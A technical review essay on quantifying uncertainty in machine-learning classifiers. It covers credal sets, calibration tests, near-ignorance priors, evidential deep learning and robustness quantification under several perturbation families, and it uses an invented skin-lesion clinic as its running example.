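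Without distribution shift, the data narrow the possibilities, but the user still has to choose a cutoff for plausibility. If 60 of 100 lesions are malignant, a true share of 0.6 fits best, 0.55 fits fairly well and 0.45 fits badly, with no natural boundary between plausible and implausible. Data sets also rarely contain 100 identical cases. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that a learner typically has at most one outcome for each exact combination of features. The learner has to use information from similar cases, so its estimates depend on assumptions about which cases are similar.

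Detavernier and De Bock conclude that we typically cannot know how representative the training data are or how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. Still, not all sets are equally good, because data can rule out many candidates given assumptions about how the data relate to the new case. The best replies to the argument supply or test such assumptions.

Conformal prediction is the most direct answer because it calculates the size from data once the user has chosen an error rate and a measure of closeness. But it assumes exchangeability, which here means that the second hospital's patients resemble the first's, and that is in doubt.

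### Testing a set for calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the lesions it gives a 70% probability of malignancy, 70% should be malignant. If a credal set built from an ensemble contains the true distribution for every case, some mixture of the models reproduces those distributions and is therefore calibrated. So if no mixture is calibrated, at least one set must exclude the true distribution.

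In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test whether the models in a credal set can be combined into a calibrated mixture. They train a small neural network to weight the models for each case so that the mixture is accurate and well calibrated, then measure the mixture's calibration error on separate labelled data. To estimate how much error chance alone would cause, they repeatedly draw artificial labels from the mixture's probabilities and recalculate the error. They reject the credal set if the real error exceeds 95% of the simulated errors.

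*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) used an earlier test, which looked for one mixture of the models that was calibrated across all cases. The new test lets the mixture vary, because one model may be better for some patients and another for others. In simulations with two classes, it rejected correct sets about as often as intended, though sometimes slightly more. It also rejected nearly all the incorrect sets, including those that only narrowly missed the truth. It did worse with one of the four measures of calibration error.

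The results on real images were less clear. Jürgens and colleagues tested six ensembles on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and six on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They tested each ensemble with two measures of calibration error. The choice of measure didn't change the conclusion for any of the CIFAR-10 ensembles, but it did for four of the six CIFAR-100 ensembles. For one of those four, the test found no evidence against the set with the first measure but gave the strongest possible rejection with the second.

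Passing the test is weak evidence, as Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives every patient in a clinic a 6% risk of cancer is calibrated if 6% of them have it, although this figure may be wrong for every individual. One CIFAR-10 ensemble with an accuracy of only 51% passed, while two with an accuracy of about 90% failed. A set that contains every distribution can never fail, because it always includes the true one.

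The test can therefore show that a set is wrong but not that it is right. Jürgens and colleagues suggest enlarging a rejected set until it contains a calibrated mixture, which would give a minimum size but no maximum. The test also needs labelled cases from the setting where the classifier will be used. Labels from the old hospital can only show whether the set was adequate there.

### Unlabelled data and domain knowledge

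A new hospital often has records of patients' features before it has their diagnoses. These can reveal a shift, but what they imply about the classes depends on what stayed the same. In the first section's invented clinic, 8% of lesions had irregular borders, and 62.5% of those were malignant. Suppose 20% of lesions at a new hospital have irregular borders. Three explanations fit:

| What stayed the same | Probability that an irregular lesion is malignant |
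|---|---|
| The probability of malignancy for each type of border | 0.63 |
| How often malignant lesions and benign lesions have irregular borders | 0.87 |
| The share of all lesions that are both malignant and irregular | 0.25 |

Under the third explanation, all the additional irregular lesions are benign, and the best prediction changes from malignant to benign. Detavernier and De Bock write that only labelled data from the test distribution can reduce uncertainty due to shift. This claim is too strong if the user has good reason to accept one of the explanations, but the unlabelled records do not provide such a reason.

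Domain knowledge can justify the choice of a set. Suppose dermatologists are confident that the proportion of malignant lesions with irregular borders is the same at every hospital, and that the same holds for benign lesions. Suppose also that a cancer registry suggests that between 3% and 12% of the new hospital's lesions are malignant. The probability that an irregular lesion is malignant then lies between 0.45 and 0.78. A credal classifier would return both classes, because neither is more probable across the whole range. Someone who disagreed could dispute the registry's figures or the claim about borders, whereas it is hard to know how to dispute a cut-off of α = 0.5.

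This is the strongest reply in practice, but it relies on information that the training data lack, which supports the original argument. It is also hard to apply to images, because few experts could put a limit on how much the distribution of pixels will change. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* spaces its assumed shifts evenly because it has no domain knowledge to justify favouring any of them.

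### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If a set is too narrow, the classifier returns wrong classes without a flag. If it is too wide, it flags almost everything. Suppose 60% of lesions of some type are malignant, and a clinic will set its classifier using the next 20 it sees. The class counts vary by chance, so the output does too. The probabilities of each output for three values of s are:

| s | Malignant only (the better choice) | Benign only (the worse choice) | Both classes |
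|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 13% | 12% |
| 5 | 42% | 2% | 56% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.03% | 95% |

Raising s from 1 to 5 removes most of the wrong determinate outputs but also many of the right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a review costs and how much harm a wrong prediction does, so counting more lesions would not settle it. Detavernier and De Bock let the set grow until the prediction changes instead of fixing its size in advance.

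Löhr and colleagues describe the trade-off with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true distribution, and efficiency is 1 minus the average length of the probability intervals. Always predicting the set of all possible distributions gives a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0. One method is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. They could estimate coverage because their test data had labels from many people, as in ChaosNLI.

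Lowering their cut-off α raises coverage but makes the sets worse at another job. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then used the entropy gap to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. They scored the result by the probability that a random house number has a higher gap than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.948 with α = 1, 0.862 with α = 0.6 and only 0.582 with α = 0.2. Networks with a low likelihood disagree even about familiar images, which hides the extra disagreement about unfamiliar ones. A set that is more likely to contain the truth can therefore be a worse warning of unfamiliar cases. (In theory, α = 1 leaves only the best-fitting model. In practice, the ensemble still contains several networks that fit about equally well.)

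### When near-ignorance prevents learning

Admitting every possible prior, the most cautious approach, makes learning impossible because the posterior probabilities remain completely vague whatever the data. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) recall Walley's proof of this in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*.

Walley's solution was near-ignorance, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. Before any data, the model's probability for the next outcome ranges from 0 to 1, but fixing s, the weight given to the prior, lets data narrow that range. With s = 1, after ten patients who are all ill, the probability that the next patient is ill lies between 10/11 and 1.

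Piatti and colleagues show that this solution fails if the observations can be wrong. Suppose a clinic can only tell whether patients are ill by using a test that gives 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. After ten positive results, the probability that the next patient is ill still ranges from 0 to 1. The range would be the same after a million results, and with any error rates above zero.

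This is because the set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that nobody is ill. A single positive result from a perfect test would refute that belief, but any positive from an imperfect test could be false. Ten positives favour "everyone is ill" over "nobody is ill" by a factor of about 10²⁰, but if the prior odds are 10³⁰ to one in favour of "nobody is ill", illness remains extremely unlikely. However much evidence the clinic collects, the set contains a prior extreme enough to outweigh it.

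A Bayesian with one ordinary prior can usually ignore a tiny error rate because it hardly affects the result, but Piatti and colleagues warn that users of near-ignorant sets of priors cannot. Training labels can also be wrong. If a credal classifier predicted from class counts alone and allowed for any chance of mislabelling in either direction, it would return every class for every lesion. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by treating the labels as certain.

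Excluding the most extreme priors would restore learning, but the user would have to decide which ones to exclude. Piatti and colleagues recommend developing priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance priors. They accept that this may mean giving up Walley's aim that answers should not depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities.

### The same choices in epistemic uncertainty measures

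Measures based on second-order distributions need a prior, or a substitute for one, instead of a boundary between plausible and implausible models. In the earlier example of six malignant and four benign lesions, a flat prior gives a posterior variance of 0.019 for the probability of malignancy. A prior worth 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions gives 0.0023, about eight times lower. *Position* lists the choice of prior among the practical difficulties of Bayesian neural networks, where the prior covers thousands or millions of parameters whose meaning nobody knows.

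The spread of an ensemble's predictions depends partly on how the networks are initialized. Löhr and colleagues show that networks with ordinary random initialization start by giving all classes nearly equal probabilities, so the measured spread is close to zero before they have learned anything and increases during training. With Löhr and colleagues' extreme initialization, the spread starts at its maximum and falls as the networks learn, as epistemic uncertainty should. But its final level depends on when training stops, which the researchers set through α.

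### Why minimising a loss does not give honest uncertainty

Evidential deep learning tries to avoid both priors and ensembles by training one network to output a second-order distribution directly. A classifier can learn ordinary probabilities by training with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues examined whether a loss could similarly train a network to report its epistemic uncertainty correctly.

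Two minimal requirements have been proposed for reported uncertainty. It should tend to fall as data accumulate, and with unlimited data it should vanish, leaving only the true probabilities. The commonly used losses have been proved to fail these requirements.

The simplest approach is to average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. Suppose a network reports a distribution for the probability of malignancy with average m and variance v. If y is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, the average squared error is

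(m − y)² + v.

Whatever the labels are, the loss is lowest when v is zero. The network therefore minimizes its loss by outputting complete certainty, even when its data include only one lesion. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use.

The usual remedy adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a flat distribution. If λ is too small, the network's estimated uncertainty is still zero, and if λ is too large, some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs may leave a gap between these two ranges of λ, but argue that tighter bounds would narrow it. One could also shrink λ as data accumulate, but then the designer would be imposing the uncertainty.

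They illustrate the effect of λ by simulating coin tosses and measuring the entropy of the reported distribution, which ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance). After ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. Each tenfold increase in λ meant that ten times as many tosses were needed to reach an entropy of about 4.9: 1,000 with λ = 0.1, 10,000 with λ = 1 and 100,000 with λ = 10.

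The paper's formula applies the penalty to every training example. The best spread then depends on λ and the observed frequency of heads, but not on the number of tosses, so more data would not reduce it. The reported uncertainty did fall with more tosses, so the simulation apparently applied the penalty once to the whole data set.

Labels contain too little information to identify the right second-order distribution. A distribution that is flat from 0 to 1 and one concentrated at 0.5 both imply that half of the labels will be malignant, so a network that sees one label per case cannot learn which is right. Bengs and colleagues add that no "true" second-order distribution exists to be learned, since the class probabilities for a case are fixed and only the learner's knowledge of them varies. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends this work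 to the question of what a proper scoring rule for second-order distributions would look like. Javanmardi and colleagues summarize the two papers as proving that ordinary labels cannot yield unbiased second-order predictions without strong prior assumptions.

Studies of evidential networks support the same conclusion. Jürgens and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the networks' uncertainty with how much a model's predictions vary across fresh training samples. The two differed substantially, according to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the networks' uncertainty values are relative, not absolute. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that the networks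 are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They find that the networks can do well on practical tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

Relative uncertainty values may be enough to flag unreliable predictions if the arbitrary choices affect all cases alike. An accuracy-rejection curve depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every uncertainty value would leave it unchanged. But the choices may not affect all cases alike. Bengs and colleagues argue that a penalized network gains little by narrowing its distribution when the true probability is near 0.5, and more when it is near 0 or 1. Two cases with equal evidence could then get different epistemic uncertainties, and the ranking would partly reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

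## How large a perturbation a prediction survives

The training data cannot show how large a set of plausible models should be, so Detavernier and De Bock let the size vary. They start with a set that contains only the learned distribution and enlarge it until it contains a distribution that predicts a different class. The size at which this happens is the prediction's robustness value, and they call the method robustness quantification. A high value means the learned distribution could be quite wrong and still lead to the same class.

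### The credal flag at every size

Detavernier and De Bock call any set of distributions that contains the learned one a perturbation. A perturbation family has one such set for each size. The set of size 0 contains only the learned distribution, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. A prediction is robust at a given size if every distribution in that set gives the predicted class a higher probability than any other class. The robustness value is the smallest size at which this fails. It is 0 if two classes tie for the highest probability in the learned distribution, and in a 2026 paper they set it to infinity if no size changes the prediction.

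A prediction is robust at some size exactly when a credal classifier that uses the set of that size has a determinate output. The robustness value therefore contains the credal flag for every size at once. Take three lesions with different values:

| Robustness value | Flag at size 0.05 | Flag at size 0.15 | Flag at size 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.10 | no | yes | yes |
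| 0.20 | no | no | yes |

A credal classifier produces one of the three columns on the right, depending on the size of the credal set its designer chose. The robustness value can be used to reproduce all three columns and to rank the lesions. It doesn't include the list of remaining classes, so a doctor who sees a value of 0.02 for a diagnosis can't tell from that number which other condition to consider.

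In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) describe the size of any set that a prediction survives as a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty it can tolerate. In slides from the same year, De Bock explains that uncertainty quantification measures how different the learned and test distributions are, while robustness quantification measures how different they can be without changing the prediction.

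### Where the idea comes from

The method grew out of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's results change when its parameters do. Some of that work varies one parameter at a time. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) defines the admissible deviation of a parameter as how far it can move up or down without changing the most likely value of some variable, such as the stage of a patient's cancer.

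*Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, 2014) lets all the parameters vary at once, and shows why this matters with a small example of two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. X is true with probability 0.45. Y is true with probability 0.2 if X is true, and with probability 0.9 if X is false. The most probable combination is "X false, Y true", at 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, and the next is "X true, Y false", at 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36.

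Changing any one or two of the three parameters by 0.06 leaves the first combination more probable. Changing all three by that amount can reverse the order, giving the second combination a probability of 0.51 × 0.86 ≈ 0.44 and the first 0.49 × 0.84 ≈ 0.41. Testing the parameters one at a time would miss this reversal. The smallest change that removes the lead is 0.05 in all three parameters, which gives both combinations a probability of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

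De Bock and colleagues show that a prediction's robustness can be checked without examining every distribution in the set. It is enough to find the largest ratio of a rival outcome's probability to the predicted outcome's probability under any distribution in the set. If that ratio is below 1, the prediction is robust at that perturbation size. They then find the critical size by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half in which the answer changes.

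### Changing the model instead of the input

Robustness quantification changes the probabilities in the model and keeps the input fixed. Many machine learning papers instead use "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes to the input, such as altered pixels in a photograph, while the model stays fixed. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) measures adversarial robustness by the minimum distance a test input must move before the relationship between the model's prediction and the true one changes.

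A prediction can survive a large change to the model's probabilities but not a small change to the input, or the reverse. In the invented clinic from the first section, a lesion with a regular border is benign with a probability of 0.99, so the model would have to be badly wrong for benign to be the worse choice. Yet changing the border, the only recorded feature, to irregular switches the prediction to malignant. Now suppose a network gives malignancy a probability of 0.51 for a photograph and for every image that remotely resembles it. A tiny change to the probabilities could reverse that prediction, although no small change to the pixels would.

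Detavernier and De Bock add that research on adversarial robustness usually rates a whole classifier, although it sometimes rates individual inputs.

### Contaminating the whole distribution

The simplest perturbation family is epsilon-contamination. Its set of size ε contains every mixture

(1 − ε)p + εp*,

where p is the learned distribution and p* can be any distribution at all. One way to picture this is that a share ε of the new patients come from an unknown population, about which the user assumes nothing.

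For a lesion with features f, let p₁ be the joint probability of f and the predicted class, and p₂ the joint probability of f and the runner-up. Their difference, D = p₁ − p₂, is the joint margin. The unknown population does the most damage if all its patients have exactly the features f and belong to the runner-up class. The two joint probabilities then become

(1 − ε)p₁ and (1 − ε)p₂ + ε.

They are equal when (1 − ε)D = ε, so the robustness value is

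ε = D / (1 + D).

Since D is at most 1, the value is at most one half. In the invented clinic, D is 0.02 for an irregular border and 0.90 for a regular one, which gives values of 0.0196 and 0.47. If about 2% of a new hospital's patients came from a population where everyone had a benign lesion with an irregular border, malignant would no longer be the better prediction for irregular-bordered lesions.

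The value rises whenever D rises, so it ranks predictions in the same order as the joint margin. Detavernier and De Bock see the use of joint probabilities as the crucial difference from the ordinary margin of confidence, which uses conditional probabilities. The joint margin cannot exceed the probability of the combination of feature values, which shrinks quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, with an average probability of about 0.001. With many features, a low value may therefore mostly reflect how rare the combination is.

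Lassance and De Bock (2026) note in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* that when a feature is continuous, global contamination typically gives every prediction a robustness value of zero. Suppose the feature is the exact diameter of the lesion. However small the unknown population is, its diameters can cluster so tightly around this patient's that its patients outnumber all others near that diameter.

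#### Contamination and imaginary observations

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which adds s imaginary observations to n observed cases, is a form of contamination. It gives the same interval as contaminating the observed frequency of a class with ε = s/(n + s).

For six malignant and four benign lesions, D is 0.2 and the robustness value is 0.167, which corresponds to s = 2. This agrees with the earlier rule that the output is determinate only if the counts differ by more than s. For 51 malignant and 49 benign lesions, D is 0.02 and the robustness value is 0.0196, which also corresponds to s = 2. The first prediction is more than eight times as robust as the second when measured by ε, but the two are equally robust when measured by s, the number of imaginary observations. So even when the size of the perturbation is left open, the comparison depends on the unit used to measure it.

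### Contaminating the parts of a naive Bayes classifier

Naive Bayes multiplies together probabilities from several distributions. Detavernier and De Bock's local version contaminates each of these distributions separately, using the same ε for all of them. Every distribution in the resulting set is itself a naive Bayes classifier. They took the idea from the naive credal classifier.

The least favourable choice multiplies every factor of the predicted class by 1 − ε and replaces every factor x of the runner-up with (1 − ε)x + ε. Dividing both products by the same power of 1 − ε leaves an equation in t = ε/(1 − ε):

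p₁ = (p(c) + t) × (p(f₁ | c) + t) × … × (p(f_N | c) + t),

where c is the rival class and N is the number of features. The right side grows steadily with t, so a computer can find the solution by bisection. With several rivals, the one that catches up first determines the value.

Take a classifier with one feature. The predicted class has a probability of 0.6, and the observed feature has a probability of 0.5 within it. For the other class, the numbers are 0.4 and 0.25. The joint probabilities are

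0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

D is 0.20, so the global value is 0.20/1.20, or about 0.167. For the local value, the equation is

(0.4 + t)(0.25 + t) = 0.30.

Its positive solution is t ≈ 0.228, so ε = t/(1 + t) ≈ 0.186.

The values 0.167 and 0.186 are sizes on different scales, so they don't show that the prediction is more robust locally than globally. At the same ε, neither the local nor the global set contains the other. Local contamination reduces the joint probability of the predicted class twice, once for each factor, while global contamination reduces it once. But global contamination can place the entire unknown population in the runner-up class. These patients then make up a share of that class larger than ε, so they can raise the feature's probability within it by more than local contamination allows.

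The restriction to naive Bayes classifiers matters most when the independence assumption is false. In the earlier example of ten features that always occur together, the classifier predicted malignant with a probability of 0.96 but was wrong 61% of the time. The local value of this prediction is about 0.12, not far below the 0.186 in the example above. The local set never contains the true distribution, however large it grows, because the features depend on each other in that distribution. The global value is only 0.0017, so a global flag would catch this prediction, but it would also catch many correct ones with equally rare features.

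#### Generative forests

Detavernier and De Bock apply the same approach to generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. Each branch of a tree splits the cases into two groups and assigns each group a weight, and each group at the end of a path has its own class probabilities. The method perturbs the weights but keeps the class probabilities fixed and the trees equally important.

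Under their formulas, a prediction can get the highest possible value even when every group it draws on is almost evenly split. Suppose that every end group compatible with a lesion's features favours malignant, even if only by 51% to 49%. Any mixture of these groups also favours malignant, so no contamination of the weights below size 1 can change the prediction.

### Other perturbation families

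De Bock and colleagues first used a family that let each number in the model move up or down by a fixed amount. In 2026, Detavernier and De Bock generalized the local method to any perturbation of a model's parts and worked out two more examples. They call both of them balls because each contains every distribution within a certain distance of the learned one.

A total-variation ball of size δ contains every distribution whose total-variation distance from the learned one is at most δ. A chi-squared ball uses a different measure,

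Σ (q′(x) − q(x))² / q(x),

where q is the learned distribution, q′ is the alternative and x runs over the outcomes. Dividing by q(x) makes a change to a rare outcome count for more than an equal change to a common one. The table shows how far a single probability can move under each family at size 0.1.

| Family | Learned probability 0.50 | Learned probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-contamination | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.009 to 0.109 |
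| Total variation | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Chi-squared | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0 to 0.04 |

The chi-squared ball allows the largest change in the common outcome's probability and the smallest in the rare outcome's. Contamination and total variation both allow the rare outcome to become about eleven times as probable as the model estimates, but only total variation also allows its probability to fall to zero.

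To find the robustness value of a naive Bayes prediction with two classes, we put every factor of the predicted class at the bottom of its range and every factor of the rival at the top. For the classifier with one feature, total variation gives

(0.6 − δ)(0.5 − δ) = (0.4 + δ)(0.25 + δ),

so δ is about 0.114. The chi-squared ball gives about 0.058. The same prediction now has four robustness values: 0.167, 0.186, 0.114 and 0.058. None of them is wrong, but they only make sense in comparison with other values from the same family.

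Different perturbation families can rank predictions the same way. If the family is a total-variation ball around the whole joint distribution, the smallest change that removes the lead D moves D/2 of probability from the predicted class to the runner-up. The robustness value is therefore D/2, which gives the same ranking as global contamination.

#### The constant-odds-ratio metric

Lassance and De Bock wanted a metric that also works with continuous features and with discriminative classifiers, which learn only conditional probabilities. Under their distance, two distributions are close if the odds between any two events are similar in both. The distance, k, is the largest factor by which the alternative distribution multiplies any learned probability, divided by the smallest such factor. With continuous features, the same calculation uses probability densities.

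The predicted class starts p₁/p₂ times as probable as the runner-up. An alternative distribution can shrink this lead by a factor of k at most, so the prediction survives as long as k is smaller than p₁/p₂. Lassance and De Bock also prove that some distribution with k equal to p₁/p₂ does remove the lead. They convert k to a scale from 0 to 1 by taking 1 − 1/k, which makes the robustness value

1 − p₂/p₁ = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁.

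This is the margin as a share of the predicted class's probability. Dividing p₁ and p₂ by the probability of the features doesn't change it, so the conditional probabilities are enough to compute it.

The distribution that Lassance and De Bock construct for their proof makes the runner-up class more common and the predicted class less common, but doesn't change how features are distributed within each class. If the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.4, the prediction survives until the ratio of runner-up to predicted cases is 1.5 times what the model estimates. At 0.9 and 0.1, it survives until the ratio is nine times the estimate.

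### When two families reverse the order

Contamination and the odds-ratio metric can disagree completely about which of two predictions is more robust. Consider two inputs to a classifier with two classes:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Probability of the features | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Joint probabilities | 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.0009 and 0.0001 |
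| Global contamination value | 0.038 | 0.0008 |
| Odds-ratio value | 0.33 | 0.89 |

A clinic that could review only one of these cases would choose input 2 under contamination and input 1 under the odds-ratio metric. So few of the known patients have input 2's features that an unknown population making up 0.08% of all patients is enough to overturn its prediction. The odds-ratio metric rules out such a population because adding it would multiply the probability of one rare combination by about nine while leaving almost everything else unchanged, which is a large distance under that metric.

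Both families are defensible. Among 1,000 training cases, about one would have the features of input 2, so the classifier's 0.9 rests mostly on its modelling assumptions, and a low robustness value seems appropriate. But with many features almost every input is rare, so a metric that mainly reflects rarity may not identify the predictions likely to be wrong. The choice depends on whether the user is more worried about a cluster of unusual patients or a moderate error in all the probabilities. Detavernier and De Bock leave open which perturbations suit which models and contexts.

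Adversarial robustness has the same difficulty. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* notes that different definitions of distance give different values and can even lead to different behaviour.

### With two classes, the odds-ratio metric is confidence

Lassance and De Bock show how their metric departs from the highest class probability when there are many classes. With two classes it never does, a consequence of their formula that they do not spell out. If the predicted class has a conditional probability of m, the other class has 1 − m, and the robustness value is

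1 − (1 − m)/m = 2 − 1/m.

This rises whenever m rises, so the odds-ratio metric ranks predictions exactly as the maximum probability does. The conditional margin and the entropy also give the same ranking, so all four produce the same accuracy-rejection curve. An experiment on a two-class data set therefore cannot show a difference between the odds-ratio metric and ordinary confidence.

The metric also inherits the weaknesses of confidence. The naive Bayes prediction for which the classifier counted one piece of evidence ten times has an odds-ratio value of 0.96, although it is wrong more than half the time.

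With three or more classes, the metric can distinguish predictions that have the same maximum probability. The distributions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have values of 0.02 and 0.50. But the metric can also give a poor prediction a high value. Suppose one of ten classes has a probability of 0.28 and the other nine have 0.08 each. The value is 0.71, more than twice that of a two-class prediction at 0.6 to 0.4. Yet if the probabilities are right, the ten-class prediction is wrong 72% of the time and the two-class one 40%. The ten-class prediction is very likely to be the best choice available but still likely to be wrong, because robustness to epistemic uncertainty does not protect against aleatoric uncertainty. Detavernier and De Bock accept that robustness quantification would be useless if all uncertainty were aleatoric.

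#### Two replies

The derivation above gives confidence a second meaning. A prediction at 0.9 is likely to be correct according to the model, and it also survives a ninefold error in the odds. Detavernier and De Bock write that a single measure can have both an uncertainty interpretation and a robustness interpretation, and that such a measure would be perfect because it would capture both aspects of reliability. But the odds-ratio metric still ranks predictions in the same order as confidence, so it ranks them badly whenever confidence does.

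Lassance and De Bock also acknowledge that their metric, like many uncertainty measures, may favour overconfident predictions. They recommend calibrating the model, where possible, before calculating robustness.

How much this helps depends on the calibration method. Temperature scaling, a common one, divides all of a network's class scores by the same positive constant T before converting them to probabilities. This raises the ratio p₁/p₂ to the power 1/T. Larger ratios remain larger, so the odds-ratio ranking stays the same for any number of classes. The robustness values change, which matters when applying a cut-off but not when only ranking predictions.

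A method that corrects groups of cases separately can also change the prediction itself. In the naive Bayes example, only 39% of labelled lesions rated 0.96 would be malignant, so the correction would change their prediction to benign. However, the labels would have to come from the hospital where the clinic uses the classifier, which brings back the problem of distribution shift.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

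A robustness value depends on the least favourable distribution at each perturbation size, however implausible. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2014 paper, objected that this analysis may sometimes be too pessimistic and suggested looking for a probabilistic guarantee instead. De Bock and colleagues replied that worst-case analysis usually looks for a quantity's worst value, such as the highest failure probability, whereas they examine whether the most probable outcome changes. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer the objection, because one implausible distribution is still enough to make a prediction count as fragile. The reviewer nevertheless conceded that part of the criticism may have been "a bit philosophical" and raised the paper's score.

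Under global contamination, robustness values can be pessimistic because each assumes that all the contamination falls on one type of case. Suppose a clinic sees ten types of lesion, each with a joint margin of 0.02. Each prediction has a robustness value of 0.0196, so an unknown population making up about 2% of patients could overturn any one of them, but only if everyone in that population had that type of lesion. Overturning all ten predictions at once requires a combined shift of 0.20, so the contamination must reach 0.20/1.20, or about 17%. A clinic that worried about all ten because of a possible 2% contamination would be too pessimistic, since contamination of that size could overturn at most one of them.

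This pessimism can harm the ranking of predictions only if it affects some more than others. That happens when some features are much rarer than others, as the two inputs above show.

### Does robustness quantification avoid choosing a set?

In his slides, De Bock identifies the arbitrariness of credal sets as the problem with imprecise probabilities, the field that works with sets of distributions. Detavernier and De Bock say robustness quantification has an important advantage over credal classification and epistemic uncertainty measures because nobody has to determine which perturbation, or which size, is "correct".

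Users can rank predictions by robustness without choosing the size of the credal set, but they have to choose a size to act on the robustness values themselves. A clinic that always reviews the 50 least robust of its 200 predictions never has to decide how wrong its model might be. But a clinic that reviews every prediction with a value below 0.05 has chosen the set of size 0.05. Apart from ties at the boundary, it will flag the same predictions as a credal classifier with that set.

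In either case, the user still has to choose the family. Detavernier and De Bock acknowledge that there are many ways to construct one, and Lassance and De Bock call their own choice of distance "somewhat arbitrary". The user also has to decide whether to perturb the whole distribution or its parts. Even within the local version for naive Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock mention that one could instead contaminate each part by a different amount and add up the amounts.

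The definition of a family places almost no limit on these choices. For any finite list of inputs, in any order, the set of size 1 can contain every distribution that differs from the learned one only in the class probabilities for the first input. The set of size 2 can also allow changes for the second input, and so on. These sets satisfy both conditions for a perturbation family, and the resulting robustness values rank the inputs in the order of the list. Some family therefore produces even the worst possible ranking. Nobody would propose such a family, but ruling it out requires a judgement about which errors are realistic, and users of credal sets have to make the same kind of judgement.

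Robustness quantification still offers a guarantee, which Lassance and De Bock state for any family based on a distance. If the distance between the true and learned distributions is less than the robustness value, both give the same predicted class. This holds whatever the source of the error, including distribution shift. By design, the method doesn't measure how far away the true distribution is, so it can't establish whether the guarantee applies to a given prediction.

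Knowledge from outside the training data can sometimes fill this gap, if the size of the perturbation corresponds to a quantity people know about. In the invented clinic, a lesion with an irregular border is malignant with a probability of 0.625, so malignant is 5/3 times as probable as benign. Suppose again that dermatologists are confident that only the share of malignant lesions differs between hospitals. The prediction then survives until the odds of malignancy among all lesions fall by a factor of 5/3, which happens when the share of malignant lesions falls from 6% to about 3.7%. Based on the cancer registry in the previous section, the share could be anywhere between 3% and 12%. That range includes shares below 3.7%, so the new hospital could not rely on this prediction.

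## What to do with a flagged prediction

A clinic that cannot rely on a prediction still has to decide what to do for the patient. It can hand the case to a doctor, report several possible diagnoses, collect more data, or choose the action that does the least harm if the model is wrong. These responses require different information.

| Response | What the clinic has to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
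| Hand over to a doctor | How likely the prediction is to be correct | Confidence or total uncertainty, checked against past cases |
| Return several classes | Which classes are still plausible | The output of a credal classifier |
| Collect more data | Whether learning more could change the decision | An epistemic measure based on that decision |
| Act cautiously | How badly each action could turn out | Lower and upper probabilities |

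A robustness value can put cases in order for review, but it gives neither the remaining classes nor the chance of an error.

### Abstaining when the probabilities are known

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.8 for handing the case to a doctor. The 0.8 might be the reward for a doctor who is right 95% of the time, with 0.15 subtracted for the review. The average reward for predicting the most probable class equals that class's probability, so the classifier should predict only if that probability exceeds 0.8.

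This is Chow's rule (Chow, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, 1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it in terms of costs. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the classifier should abstain when the top probability is at most 1 − c. An abstention cost of 0.2 gives the same threshold of 0.8. When some errors cost more than others, the classifier should abstain if the expected loss from predicting is at least the cost of abstaining, which is the general form of the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

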